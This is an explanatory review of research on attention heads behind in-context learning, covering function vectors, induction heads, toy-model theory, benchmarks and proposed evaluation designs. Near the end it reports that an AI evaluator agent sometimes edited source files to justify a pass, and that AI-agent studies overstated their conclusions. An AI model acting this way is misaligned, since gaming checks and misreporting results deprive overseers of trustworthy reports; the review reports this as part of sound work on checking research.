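He and colleagues found that even models of neighbouring sizes can need different numbers of attention heads for the same task. Three instruction-tuned models from one family recalled countries' capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy. By the 90% criterion, the models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters needed exactly three heads and the one with 1.5 billion needed exactly two, so the number did not rise or fall steadily with size.

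### Function vectors in 36 models

Todd and colleagues, like Hendel and colleagues, demonstrated their vectors in a handful of models. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tried both methods much more widely, on up to 36 models from 14 families with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They used 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translation. For each model and task, they asked how much of the accuracy with five examples a vector could restore on prompts with none:

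| Method | At least 50% restored | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% of pairs | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, tuned | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

With default settings, a function vector restored at least 90% of five-example accuracy in only a fifth of the model–task pairs. To tune the vectors, Da Silva and colleagues tried eight numbers of heads (from 2 to 1,024), eight strengths and every layer, which makes up to 2,048 combinations in a 32-layer model. They kept the best score for each pair on a test of only 50 questions, so luck probably inflates the 52%, and they describe their count as optimistic. The task-vector figure covers slightly fewer models because software changes kept them from testing Gemma 2 and OLMo 2.

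Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' numbers of layers and heads, vocabulary sizes, activation functions and other features, but none of these explained which models responded. Models with further training after pretraining, such as instruction tuning, did better on average with function vectors but worse with task vectors.

#### A failed vector and a missing mechanism

Da Silva and colleagues conclude that the assumptions behind these methods are flawed. Their conclusion is well supported for steering, since a method that needs a new search for every model and task isn't reliable. But it doesn't follow that the models without a working vector lack FV heads.

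Tuning alone raised the share of pairs that reached 90% from 20% to 52%. The models didn't change, so in those additional pairs, the default vector must have failed because of its strength, its layer or the number of heads in it. The remaining failures could have similar causes that the search didn't cover. For example, a model might spread information about the task over several positions, while the method adds a vector at only one layer. A vector might also encode the task correctly but do little for a model that needs the examples for something else, such as the format of the answer.

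A working vector doesn't prove that the mechanism is the same either. In one version of Mistral 7B, the capitals vector had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of all the heads in the model. The search also varied the vector's strength, so vectors built from fewer heads probably didn't fail just because they were too short. Da Silva and colleagues see this as evidence against the idea that a few heads are responsible for the task. It could also mean that the FV score ranked this model's important heads too low. Translation out of English also needed more heads than most other tasks.

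Removing heads while the model answers ordinary few-shot prompts would be a more direct test. If a model has high few-shot accuracy and loses it when its top FV heads are removed, but not when matched control heads are removed, it depends on the FV heads even if no function vector steers it. Da Silva and colleagues didn't run this test, so their survey measures how widely a steering method works, not how common FV heads are.

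### Which models have researchers tested?

The tests that reveal most about mechanisms tend to cover the smallest models:

| Test | Largest model |
|---|---|
| Finding FV heads by patching (Opiełka and colleagues) | Qwen 2.5 72B |
| Adding function vectors (Da Silva and colleagues) | 70 billion parameters |
| Removing induction heads and measuring few-shot accuracy (Crosbie and Shutova) | InternLM2-20B |
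| Removing FV heads and induction heads separately (Yin and Steinhardt) | Llama 2 7B |
| Changing the architecture in training (Kapl and colleagues) | 3 billion parameters |
| Weakening induction through the training loss (Şahin and colleagues) | 2.8 billion parameters |
| Comparing the causal role of heads across ten seeds (He and colleagues) | Pythia 160M |

None of the seed comparisons by Trott, Bali, He and their colleagues or in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* measured FV heads. Yin and Steinhardt's finding that FV heads matter more in larger models therefore depends on one training run per model, so it doesn't show how much the gap would vary between seeds.

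Researchers have begun to remove heads from newer models, though not always to study ICL. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, which lack the later training that turns a model into an assistant. It ranked heads by whether they combine information or merely preserve it, and accuracy on reasoning tasks fell faster when the combining heads were removed first. This ranking is not direct evidence about induction or FV heads.

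The strongest models in use in late 2026 differ greatly from those in this sample. Their developers keep the weights private, so outside researchers can't remove or patch their heads. The leading open-weight models are generally much larger than those in the table, and many are mixtures of experts. OLMoE is a useful first example, but it has about 1 billion active parameters and reached only 4.80% accuracy on the induction test, so it supports few conclusions about these larger models.

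Models also differ in their continued training. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* followed a 124-million-parameter model whose training switched from one collection of web text to another, and the same five heads passed the threshold for induction before and after the switch. But both collections were English web pages, and the second phase lasted only about 0.5 billion tokens. Instruction tuning and training on long reasoning problems change a model's task much more. Da Silva and colleagues found opposite effects for the two kinds of vector, which suggests that such training does alter how models respond to these vectors.

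Reasoning models also raise a measurement problem, because most experiments on few-shot learning examine the first token after the prompt. A reasoning model may first write out the rule that the examples follow, such as "each country comes with its capital", and then attend to that sentence when it answers. The heads that attend to the examples would then act many tokens before the answer, so a test at the answer position could miss them.

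## From small models trained on artificial tasks to language models

Much of the exact theory of ICL comes from small transformers trained from scratch on a single artificial task. A training sequence might contain inputs and outputs of a random linear function, pictures with random labels, or states of a random process. The model can do well only by using the current sequence. Singh and colleagues' clamping experiments used a model of this kind.

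Ordinary training text mixes so many patterns that researchers cannot tell which of them led a model to learn from examples in its prompt. In an artificial task, they know the best possible answer to every prompt, can change one property of the data at a time, and can train dozens of copies of a small model. If the model is simple enough, they can sometimes prove how training will proceed. But the proof covers only that model, and applying it to language models requires a further argument.

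### An induction head with three parameters

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* uses sequences of $N$ items, each followed by its label, and then repeats one of the items:

> item 1, label 1, item 2, label 2, … item N, label N, item 2

The right answer is label 2. Items and labels are random vectors of length $D$, drawn afresh for every sequence. The model has two attention layers with one head each and no MLPs. It concatenates each layer's output to the residual stream instead of adding it, which keeps the two separate.

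This model has $28D^2$ parameters, or 114,688 if $D$ is 64. The study proves that training can change only 19 combinations of them, however large $D$ is. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that each update averages over all possible data, and that rotating the vectors doesn't change the distribution of the data. Rotation then doesn't change the average gradient either, so the gradient can contain only multiples of a few fixed matrices, and the same is true of the weights throughout training.

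Only three of the 19 grew large in the experiments. One is for attending to the previous position, one for matching and one for the output, and together they make up an induction head. When only these three could change, the induction head formed in much the same way but slightly sooner.

For this three-parameter version, the study also proves that the time until the induction head forms grows as $N^2$, where $N$ is the number of pairs. Untrained attention spreads evenly, so the right label makes up only about $1/N$ of what the model retrieves, and the output parameter develops in a time proportional to $N$. The gradient on the matching parameter is smaller, about $1/N^2$, because both layers dilute the signal it depends on. This proof needs stronger assumptions, including that the question always concerns the last pair.

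### Two mechanisms for one task

The same small transformer can solve a task in different ways. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer models with MLPs on ten-state Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Before training, they drew $K$ chains, and they generated each training sequence from one of these.

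A model can predict the next state by counting which states followed the current one earlier in the sequence, which works for any chain. It can also identify which of the $K$ chains generated the sequence and use transition probabilities stored in its weights. The second method needs a shorter sequence than counting does, but it fails on a new chain.

Gibson and colleagues ablated one connection at a time and found a separate circuit for each strategy. Counting uses a "statistical induction head", which attends to all the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current one and averages them. Recognition uses a "task recognition head". The first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring states, the second layer's attention averages these codes over the whole sequence, and the last MLP combines the average with the current state. When the researchers copied this average from a chain B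 sequence into a chain A sequence, the model predicted as if the sequence came from chain B. This closely resembles the experiment in which Hendel and colleagues moved a task vector between prompts.

The number of chains decides which circuit forms:

| Number of chains | What the model develops |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Recognition |
| About 94 to 7,000 | An induction head first, and recognition after long training |
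| Above about 7,000 | An induction head that stays |

Gibson and colleagues explain the lower threshold as a race between forming the induction head and memorising the chains. The induction head forms after about the same amount of training whatever the number of chains, while memorising more chains takes longer. To test this, they slowed the learning of previous-state attention without changing the model, and the threshold roughly doubled. When they gave the model each chain's identity, which speeds up memorisation, the threshold rose about tenfold. The upper threshold seems to reflect how many chains the model can store and retrieve. Its value is less certain, because they extrapolated it from how long the switch to recognition takes, and a second method gave about 5,000.

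You can't always tell from a model's answers which circuit produced them. Gibson and colleagues built a simplified network that could only do recognition. It had no induction head, but given enough chains and a large enough task vector, it predicted new chains almost as well as possible.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studied three artificial tasks: drawing balls from urns, linear regression and classification. In all three, models moved between memorising the training tasks and using a strategy that works for new ones. A formula with three fitted parameters predicted the models' outputs almost perfectly throughout training, without access to their weights. The formula treats training as a trade-off between how well a strategy predicts and how complex it is, and memorising becomes more complex as the number of tasks grows. A behavioural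 theory like this explains which answers a model gives, but it can't identify the circuit that produces them, because two different circuits could give the same answers.

### Copying and linear regression

Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, changed the task instead of the number of tasks. They gave a two-layer model seven pictures in a hidden order, A to G. The context stated the order of every neighbouring pair, such as A before B, and the model had to give the order of one of those pairs. The hidden order changed with every sequence, so the model couldn't memorise it, but it could find the pair in the context and copy its label.

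The model developed previous-token heads in its first layer and induction heads in its second. It answered correctly for neighbouring pairs but could not infer the order of items further apart, such as B and D, although the order follows from the context. Another model of the same design learned to make such inferences when its training included pairs further apart.

Geerts and colleagues also tested a third model, trained only on in-context linear regression, on the ordering task. It could infer the order of distant pairs, and its attention was spread over many positions, with no sign of an induction circuit. This is expected, because a regression problem contains no earlier occurrence of the new input for such a circuit to match. The evidence that the circuit was absent consists of attention patterns, so it doesn't identify which heads the model needed.

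Geerts and colleagues also found that large language models made more such inferences when the prompt suggested arranging the items along a line than when it suggested a circle. Large and small models therefore behave somewhat similarly, but the prompting test doesn't show that they use similar heads.

### The inference to language models

The argument for applying these findings to language models runs roughly as follows:

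1. Language models have the same architecture as the small models.
2. Their training data have similar statistics.
3. Training puts the same pressure on them to use the context.
4. Therefore, they develop the same mechanism.

Even if all three premises are exactly true, they can at most make a shared mechanism more likely. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 models on the same 94 chains, changing only the seed. Some formed an induction head early, while others still had none after 50,000 iterations.

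#### Architecture

Theorists often simplify the transformer to make the mathematics manageable, but this can change the result. A common simplification is linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) analysed how a single attention layer learns to copy the previous token, the first half of the induction circuit. With softmax, the loss dropped suddenly at around 300 training sequences. With linear attention, it fell quickly at first as the layer learned to attend to everything equally, then levelled off and declined gradually as the copying pattern formed. A theory based on linear attention would therefore have missed the sudden drop seen with softmax.

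Leaving out MLPs also matters because the task recognition head needs an MLP in each layer, so it cannot form in the attention-only models that much of the theory describes.

#### Data

Aoyama and colleagues tested which statistics matter for the formation of induction heads by generating text from the word-pair frequencies of real web pages. They controlled how often token A reappeared after an earlier "A B" (frequency) and how often B followed it again (reliability). Induction heads formed when 10% of tokens were such reappearances and B followed 90% of the time, but not when 90% were reappearances and B followed 10% of the time, although both texts contained the same number of repeated pairs. Artificial copying tasks are usually perfectly reliable, so they are an unusually favourable case.

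Language is harder to place on Gibson's scale of task diversity because web text has no agreed list of tasks, whereas Markov chains are clearly separate tasks that can be counted. The figures 94 and 7,000 also come from one small architecture, so we can't infer from them whether a language model should favour recognition or counting, and it may well use both.

#### Training pressure

A simple check on the third premise is what happens when the context gets longer. In the Markov-chain model, the induction head's formation time grows roughly as $N/\log N$ if only the last prediction in a sequence counts, and as $N/(\log N)^2$ if every prediction counts. Here $N$ is the length of the sequence. For natural text, Aoyama and colleagues' equation gives the number of training updates needed with batch size $B$ and context length $C$:

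$$U \propto \frac{1}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}$$

The table compares the effect of doubling the context, from 256 to 512 states for the Markov chains:

| Training data | Updates needed, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Items and labels, one prediction per sequence | 4 times |
| Markov chains, one prediction per sequence | About 1.8 times |
| Markov chains, a prediction at every position | About 1.6 times |
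| Natural text, a prediction at every position | About 0.65 times |

In natural text, induction heads instead form in fewer updates when contexts are longer. Aoyama and colleagues attribute this to longer texts supplying more tokens per update and containing more repeated pairs, which outweighed the difficulty of searching a longer context in their experiments. Longer contexts still delay induction heads when training is measured in tokens, but only by about 30% for each doubling of context length. The quadratic law may therefore be correct for its own task but a poor guide to language models.

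Gibson and colleagues confirmed their scaling with plain stochastic gradient descent, but found that more sophisticated optimisers and positional encodings introduce effects their theory doesn't cover.

Olsson and colleagues' continuity argument doesn't support any of these premises, because it extrapolates from small language models to large ones, not from artificial tasks to language.

### Do language models learn in context by gradient descent?

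The best-known inference of this kind concerns gradient descent, the method that normally adjusts a model's weights during training. In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues claimed that transformers perform gradient descent on the examples in their prompt during an ordinary run, without changing their weights.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, set out the construction behind the claim. Suppose the prompt contains $N$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$ of a linear function, and a linear model $W$ predicts $Wx$ for a new input $x$. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size $\eta$, changes that prediction by

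$$\Delta W\, x = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i (y_i - Wx_i)\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

The right-hand side has the form of linear attention, where $x_i \cdot x$ is the dot product of key and query and the error $y_i - Wx_i$ is the value. One attention layer with suitable weights can therefore perform one gradient step.

For example, the pairs could be (1, 2) and (2, 4), with a new input of 3, a starting weight of 0 and a step size of 0.2. One step of gradient descent changes the weight to 1, which gives a prediction of 3. Attention gives the same prediction, 0.1 × (2·3 + 4·6) = 3. A second layer could take a second step and reach 4.5, closer to the right answer, 6.

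There is good evidence that small models trained on regression do something like gradient descent. According to a summary in *Context Collapse* (2026), their outputs closely match those of gradient descent and other standard regression methods. One theoretical result is that the best possible weights implement a single step of rescaled gradient descent.

Shen and colleagues accept that a transformer can do this, but question whether ordinary language models do. Their first objection, which concerns the third premise, is that the models in the earlier experiments were trained and tested only on regression problems in a fixed format of inputs and outputs. Language models train on general text, and their ICL emerges without any such exercise. The results of Geerts and colleagues strengthen the objection, because each account fits models whose training favoured it. The kind of training that supports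 the gradient-descent account produced no induction circuit, while a task that rewards copying did produce one.

Their second objection is that the construction needs query and key matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero, while the weights of Meta's original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model are far less sparse. This is weak evidence, because rotating the coordinates of the residual stream would fill the construction's matrices with non-zero numbers without changing the computation, so a dense matrix could still implement it.

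Changing the order of the examples is a better test. A gradient step on a whole batch gives the same result in any order, but LLaMA's predictions changed when Shen and colleagues put the same eight examples into ten different orders. The predictions changed more than those of copies fine-tuned with order-dependent methods. This rules out an exact equivalence between in-context learning and ordinary gradient descent, though an approximate equivalence could allow some sensitivity to order.

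Finally, they compared ICL with real gradient descent by fine-tuning LLaMA on the examples it would otherwise have seen in its prompt. They trained either the whole model or the value matrix of a single layer. ICL usually gave more accurate answers, and the two methods favoured different words. When the whole model was fine-tuned on eight examples, it classified 42% of news articles correctly. It needed 512 examples to reach 69%, which was comparable to the accuracy of ICL with far fewer examples.

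Fine-tuning for 200 passes over the examples poorly approximates a few gradient steps on a small model inside the transformer. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search all the places where such a model might be, and they call the equivalence an open hypothesis. Their results count against the claim that ICL in LLaMA amounts to fine-tuning on the prompt, but they don't rule out that some heads compute something like a gradient step. To show that, researchers would have to locate the errors $y_i - Wx_i$ in a language model's activations, change them by patching, and find that the answer changes as the formula predicts.

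### Models with a different architecture

Changing the architecture of a language model tests the first premise more directly. The looped model that Kapl and colleagues trained relied on induction heads more than their ordinary model did, although one might expect a looped model to need fewer of them. Strong induction heads appeared at matching places in both passes through the looped model's repeated layers. Each matching pair is one head used twice, so the number of induction heads depends on whether one counts the head once or once per pass. Kapl and colleagues counted and ablated each use separately.

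They also trained small looped models to label images with fixed labels, so the models could either use the examples in context or memorise the labels. ICL improved early and then declined as the models memorised. The looped models kept more of their ICL than ordinary models of the same depth and memorised less. This is consistent with the result on real text, where the large looped model benefited more from context. The comparison between architectures therefore had the same result on an artificial task and in language modelling. Such a comparison is easier to transfer than a formula for timing or a list of heads.

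Adding a separate copying module does reduce the number of induction heads. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, added a component that points to an earlier position and proposes the token there as the next word. The model mixes this proposal with its usual prediction:

$$p = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{usual}} + \lambda\,p_{\text{copy}}$$

The module sets $\lambda$ anew at each position. On 64 random tokens repeated once, 1.7-billion-parameter models with the module had four heads with an induction score above 0.3, while ordinary models had 13 to 15. Yet most versions with the module predicted the repeated tokens almost perfectly at every length tested, while an ordinary model with full attention did worse than random guessing once the repeated sequence reached 1,024 tokens. Adding the module to that model also raised its score on few-shot tasks with long prompts from 20.7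 to 28.3.

Someone who judged these models by their induction heads would mistake the better copier for the worse one, and ablating only attention heads would leave the copying module intact. The algorithm may have changed less than the number of heads suggests, because the module presumably still needs a previous-token head to point at B in "A B … A", as an induction head does.

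## What a systematic evaluation of in-context learning would require

Conclusions about the heads behind ICL depend on how well a study measures ICL and which models it examines. None of the studies described so far combines a broad test of ICL with planned interventions on a well-chosen sample of models, though most of the components of such an evaluation exist.

### Separating learning from prior knowledge

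A model can do well on a prompt with examples without learning how the examples pair inputs with answers. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min et al., 2022) showed that accuracy on classification and multiple-choice tasks hardly fell when the examples had randomly chosen labels. The examples still helped, largely by showing the format, the possible labels and the kind of text to expect. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei et al. (2023) flipped the labels instead, so that a positive film review was labelled "negative". Small models mostly kept to the labels' usual meanings, while large ones tended to follow the examples.

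| Labels in the examples | Answer counted as right | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The usual label | The model can do the task, whether or not it learned it from the examples |
| Random | The usual label | The model doesn't need correct pairs |
| Flipped | The opposite label | The model follows the examples against what it already knows |
| Arbitrary words, such as "lamp" and "river" | The word paired with the right class | The model learned which word goes with which class |

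Most ablation studies measure few-shot accuracy with correct labels only, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show whether the model has lost the ability to learn the pairing of inputs with labels or the ability to recognise a familiar task.

#### Hash strings and false laws

Another approach is to use test material that the model cannot recall from training. *ICLEval* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) replaces facts with hash strings, which are meaningless runs of letters and digits. In one text, "521351caba13f591" replaces a name, and the model must complete the string when "521351ca" appears later. The benchmark has 12 tasks with 2,040 items, of which 290 test copying and 1,750 test rules that the model must infer from examples, such as rearranging four words in a fixed way. In one 7-billion-parameter model, ICLEval scores almost stopped rising after 220 billion training tokens while scores on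 factual questions kept improving, which suggests that the two tests measure different things.

The highest score in the original study, by Chen and colleagues, was 0.82, for Llama 3 70B. *When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent scores of 72.25% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model and 64.31% for Llama 3.1 8B. These aren't comparable with the original scores because they seem to weight copying differently. Chen and colleagues averaged over six groups of tasks, so copying counts for a third of the total. The newer figures appear to be averages over items, where copying counts for a seventh.

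ICLEval scores can also reflect things other than learning. Llama 3 8B completed 57% of the hash strings, while the much smaller TinyLlama completed 89%. Chen and colleagues attribute this mainly to how each model splits the strings into tokens. In *Self-Improving In-Context Learning*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.97 at imitating a format and 0.07 at classifying one.

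Li and colleagues also built FakeContext-Bench, a benchmark of 3,500 questions in which the examples contradict prior knowledge, much as flipped labels do. In one question, the user presents a made-up law of mechanics, $F = Mv_f/t$, with three worked examples, then asks for the actual average net force on a real 4 kg object that speeds up from 12 to 18 m/s in 3 seconds. The false law gives 24 newtons, and the correct answer is 8. Among answers that matched either the false law's result or the correct one, GPT-5.6 Sol's were correct 55.08% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash's 13.56%. In Qwen3 base models, removing the examples raised this share by 29.83 percentage points on average, while removing the user's statement of the law raised it by only 7.53.

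A model that answers 24 has learned the rule well, so a low score here doesn't indicate weak ICL and may even go with strong ICL. When Li and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 on examples with arbitrary labels, its ICLEval score rose from 72.25% to 77.16% and its share of true answers fell from 24.12% to 8.30%. An evaluation should therefore report how well a model learns a rule separately from how well it judges when to apply it.

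#### Learning from long, new material

CL-bench, by Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), uses tasks closer to what people ask of models. Experts wrote 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. The contexts include the laws of a fictional country and the documentation for a drone delivery system. Without the context, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With it, ten models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

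These scores date from early 2026, and models have improved since. Better prompting has helped somewhat. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tested twelve methods on CL-bench and found limited gains over giving the model the full context. *Ask Before You Answer* (Qi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites 28.1% as the best result, from GPT-5.1 with a method that first works out the task's requirements.

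The low scores partly reflect strict marking. A model solves a task only if its answer meets every requirement on a list, and the average list has 16.6 items. If a model met each requirement 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would solve about $0.9^{16.6} = 17\%$ of such tasks.

*CL-bench Life* (2026) applies the same marking to 405 tasks about everyday material such as group chats and fitness logs. In October 2026, Qi and colleagues reported results for four newer models. Kimi K3 solved 19.0% of the tasks, Grok 4.7 17.5%, GPT-6-Luna 12.1% and GLM-5 9.9%. Additional prompting steps raised Grok 4.7's score to 28.4%. Without those steps, Kimi K3 met 74.6% of the individual requirements.

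Some failures on these benchmarks have little to do with learning new facts or rules. In one CL-bench Life task, a user mentions being uncomfortable with chess notation and later asks which moves would have been better. All four models answered in chess notation. In CL-bench, 35.3% of GPT-5.1's failures involved a formatting error.

Such tasks are also poorly suited to ablation, because the small models in most head studies would probably solve almost none of them.

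### Covering the whole ability

A score with examples shows how well a model does, but not how much it has gained from them. The gain from $n$ examples is:

$$\text{gain}(n) = \text{score with } n \text{ examples} - \text{score with none}$$

*EvaLearn* (2025) measures something similar over sequences of seven related problems. o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 solved 54.3% and 55.7% of the problems when they saw each one alone. When they could also see their earlier attempts and feedback on them, o3-mini rose to 64.8% and DeepSeek-R1 fell to 46.4%. Two models with similar scores on isolated problems can therefore differ greatly in how the added context affects their performance.

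The gain from in-context examples depends on how many there are. According to *MIR-Bench*, benchmarks for inferring rules typically use about ten, while newer models can fit hundreds or thousands. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (Zou, Khalifa and Wang, 2025) found that additional examples improved classification and summarisation but had no clear effect on translation and reasoning. ICLEval uses between 3 and 31 examples, but the number is fixed for each item, so it can't show how the gain changes as examples are added.

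A better test would put the same questions through every condition. For capitals, a researcher could give 0, 1, 5, 10 or 50 examples, in each of four formats: country and capital separated by a colon, an ordinary sentence, multiple choice, and another language. In half of the prompts that have examples, the right answer would also appear among them. That makes 36 conditions, four without examples and 32 with them. Because the countries stay the same, differences between the conditions can't come from some countries being harder. (Keeping the answer out is a fair test only on tasks with many possible answers, as the HAPAX results on sentiment showed.)

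The test also needs tasks that combine stored facts with an unfamiliar rule:

> Greece: s, China: g, Egypt:

The answer is "o", the last letter of Cairo. A model has to retrieve the capital, which the prompt doesn't contain, and infer a rule that was probably rare in its training data. Asking for the capital and for the last letter of "Cairo" separately would show whether a wrong answer comes from a missing fact, trouble with spelling or a failure to infer the rule.

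| Benchmark | What it covers | Main gaps for studying attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| ICLEval | Copying and simple rules, without prior knowledge | Tasks that need stored facts; the same item with more examples or in another format |
| FakeContext-Bench | False rules that compete with known facts | Cases where following the examples is right |
| CL-bench | Learning from long, new documents | Short prompts and tasks that small models can do |
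| CL-bench Life | Piecing together messy, everyday material | The same as CL-bench |
| EvaLearn | Improvement over related problems | Separating the effect of examples from that of feedback |
| The tasks from Todd and colleagues | Extractive and abstractive tasks with short answers | Unfamiliar rules; controls for answers repeated in the prompt |

The prompts also have to fit in the models' context windows. Saglam and Kalogerias left out GPT-2 because it can read only 1,024 tokens and the longest ICLEval prompts have about 2,100. Pythia's limit of 2,048 is also too short. Of the 12 models in Yin and Steinhardt's comparison of heads, 11 are GPT-2 or Pythia models, so they could not be tested on the full benchmark.

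### Choosing the models

Those 12 models are seven Pythias, four GPT-2s and one Llama 2. Models from one family share an architecture and training recipe, so their results tend to be similar, and 12 such models supply less information than 12 unrelated ones. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people in one household, and correct for it with the design effect:

$$D = 1 + (\bar m - 1)\rho, \qquad \bar m = \frac{7^2 + 4^2 + 1^2}{12} = 5.5$$

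Here $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same family, and $\bar m$ is the family size averaged over models. If $\rho$ is 0.5 and results from different families are uncorrelated, the design effect is $1 + 4.5 \times 0.5 = 3.25$. An average over the 12 models is then only as precise as one over $12/3.25 \approx 3.7$ independent models.

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption. If it were 0.2, the 12 models would count as 6.3 independent models, and if it were 0.8, they would count as 2.6. Estimating the correlation would require several models from each of many families.

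Adding more models of the same kind can lower the effective number. With $\rho$ at 0.5, four more Pythias would reduce it from 3.7 to 3.3, because the simple average would depend even more on a single family. Four models from four new families would raise it to about 6. However, testing only one model per family makes unusual results hard to explain. Llama 2 7B had very low FV scores, but with no other Llama model in the comparison, nobody can tell whether the cause is the family or that particular training run.

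#### A crossed design

Released models can't separate the effects of architecture and training data, since each developer usually changes both. Researchers would have to train models themselves and combine the factors deliberately:

| Parameters | Architectures | Training datasets | Seeds for each combination | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 2 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| 410 million | 2 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
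| 1.4 billion | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Each architecture is trained on each dataset at every size. If FV heads mattered more in one architecture, researchers could check whether that holds for both datasets. The repeated seeds show how much results vary by chance, so researchers can check whether a difference between two sizes exceeds that variation. At 1.4 billion parameters there is only one seed, so researchers would have to assume that results vary by chance about as much as they do in the smaller models.

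Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. If every run used the same amount of text, all 36 together would take about as much compute as training Pythia 6.9B twice. Researchers could then predict findings in larger released models from other families and test those predictions.

Each factor in the design reflects a decision about what a finding should describe. Biderman and colleagues argue that averaging over seeds treats the differences between them as noise, and that researchers should do this deliberately. They also note that claims about "language models" often come from models whose training text is at least 90% English, so one of the two datasets could be in another language. Controlling the training data makes it easier to study how well ICL generalises relative to what that data covered, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) do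 in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, than when a developer keeps the data secret.

### Joining behaviour and intervention

With tasks and models in place, the study itself could proceed as follows:

1. Measure the gain from examples in each model, and keep the tasks that the model can do well enough for a loss to show.
2. Choose heads on one set of prompts. Publish the list and the expected effects before testing them. For models not yet examined, publish the rule that will select the heads, including what makes a head in one model the counterpart of a head in another.
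3. On new prompts, replace the heads' outputs with averages and with outputs from other prompts, then patch between clean and corrupted prompts in both directions. Do the same to matched controls.
4. Record the log-probability of the right answer, accuracy, the loss early and late in ordinary text, and performance on an unrelated task that the model does about equally well.
5. Report the results for every model, including those where the prediction failed.

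The last step matters because an average may not describe any of the models. If removing the chosen heads lowered six models' scores by 30 points each and left six others unchanged, the average loss would be 15 points. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that models trained near the threshold of an ability can fall into such clusters by chance.

Li and colleagues followed part of this procedure in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. They used 486 false rules to find neurons in late MLPs that the examples activate and that favour the false answer. On 209 other rules, they reset these neurons to their values from prompts without examples. This shifted the model's preference from the false answer towards the true one, by 0.024 with five neurons and 0.069 with 50, while resetting matched random neurons had almost no effect. They measured the behaviour, selected the neurons and intervened on the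 same kind of prompt. But they tested only one model, and the neurons account for only a small part of its preference for the false answers.

### Checking studies by running their code

Code can fail to carry out even a good plan. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI agent that checks interpretability research by running its code. They tried it on 30 projects. In ten, AI agents had tried to replicate known results, including induction heads, and in another ten they had explored open questions. The last ten were code repositories by human researchers, including the one for function vectors.

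The checklist has 23 items:

| Part | What the evaluator checks | Projects with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence (9 items) | The conclusions match the recorded results; the researchers followed their plan and instructions, justified their choices and reported uncertainty; the effects are more than marginal | 80% |
| Reproducibility (11 items) | The code runs, does what the text describes and contains nothing redundant; another evaluator can restore the software and data, get results within 5% of the original and reach the same conclusions | Over 90% |
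| Generalisability (3 items) | The finding holds in a new model and on new data; a new method works on a similar task | Fewer, all among the human repositories |

The most common fault in coherence was missing error bars or significance tests, which affected 80% of projects (all 20 by AI agents and four of the ten by humans). In 23.3% of projects the code didn't match the plan, and the same share lacked adequate justification.

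Some of these faults are serious. One AI-written study of how a model completes acronyms reported a correlation of 0.66, but its code used only the first 20 examples, and the full set gave 0.72. Another concluded that its results strongly supported the proposed circuit, although the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. One human-written repository lacked the code for two of the experiments in its paper.

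The overall failure rates make the problem look worse than it is. Bai and colleagues ran the evaluator three times and counted a failure if it occurred in any run. They also counted missing packages and repeated blocks of code as failures, though neither makes a finding false. The evaluator and human experts agreed about repeated code in only 30 to 40% of cases.

Across the whole checklist, the evaluator agreed with human experts more than 80% of the time. It found 67 of the 87 problems the experts found, plus 51 others. Agreement dropped to about 45% on average when the evaluator could not run the code or could read only the report. The experts were three of the study's authors, and only one of them examined each project. In early runs the evaluator sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, so such agents need checking too.

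The generalisability items are a much weaker test than a crossed design. A project can pass if the finding holds for one example in one new model, and the evaluator has three tries to find a suitable one. Running code is therefore better at exposing a faulty ablation than at showing that a finding holds for other models.

### Cost, closed models and the case for studying one model

The full programme would take a great deal of work. Each CL-bench context took about 20 hours of expert work, so the whole benchmark took around 10,000 hours. Items made of hash strings take almost no work to produce, but they cover less of the ability to learn in context. Checking research also takes time. In the study by Bai and colleagues, human experts needed an average of 3.35 hours to check each human-written repository, while the AI evaluator needed about an hour.

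Lack of access to the internals of closed models limits the evaluation more than cost does. Anyone who can prompt a closed model can measure how much examples improve its performance, but only its developer can remove attention heads. Outside researchers could run the behavioural tests on closed models and the full procedure on open ones. Developers could run the same interventions on their own models and publish the results without releasing the weights. Unless they do, claims about attention heads in the strongest models will remain extrapolations.

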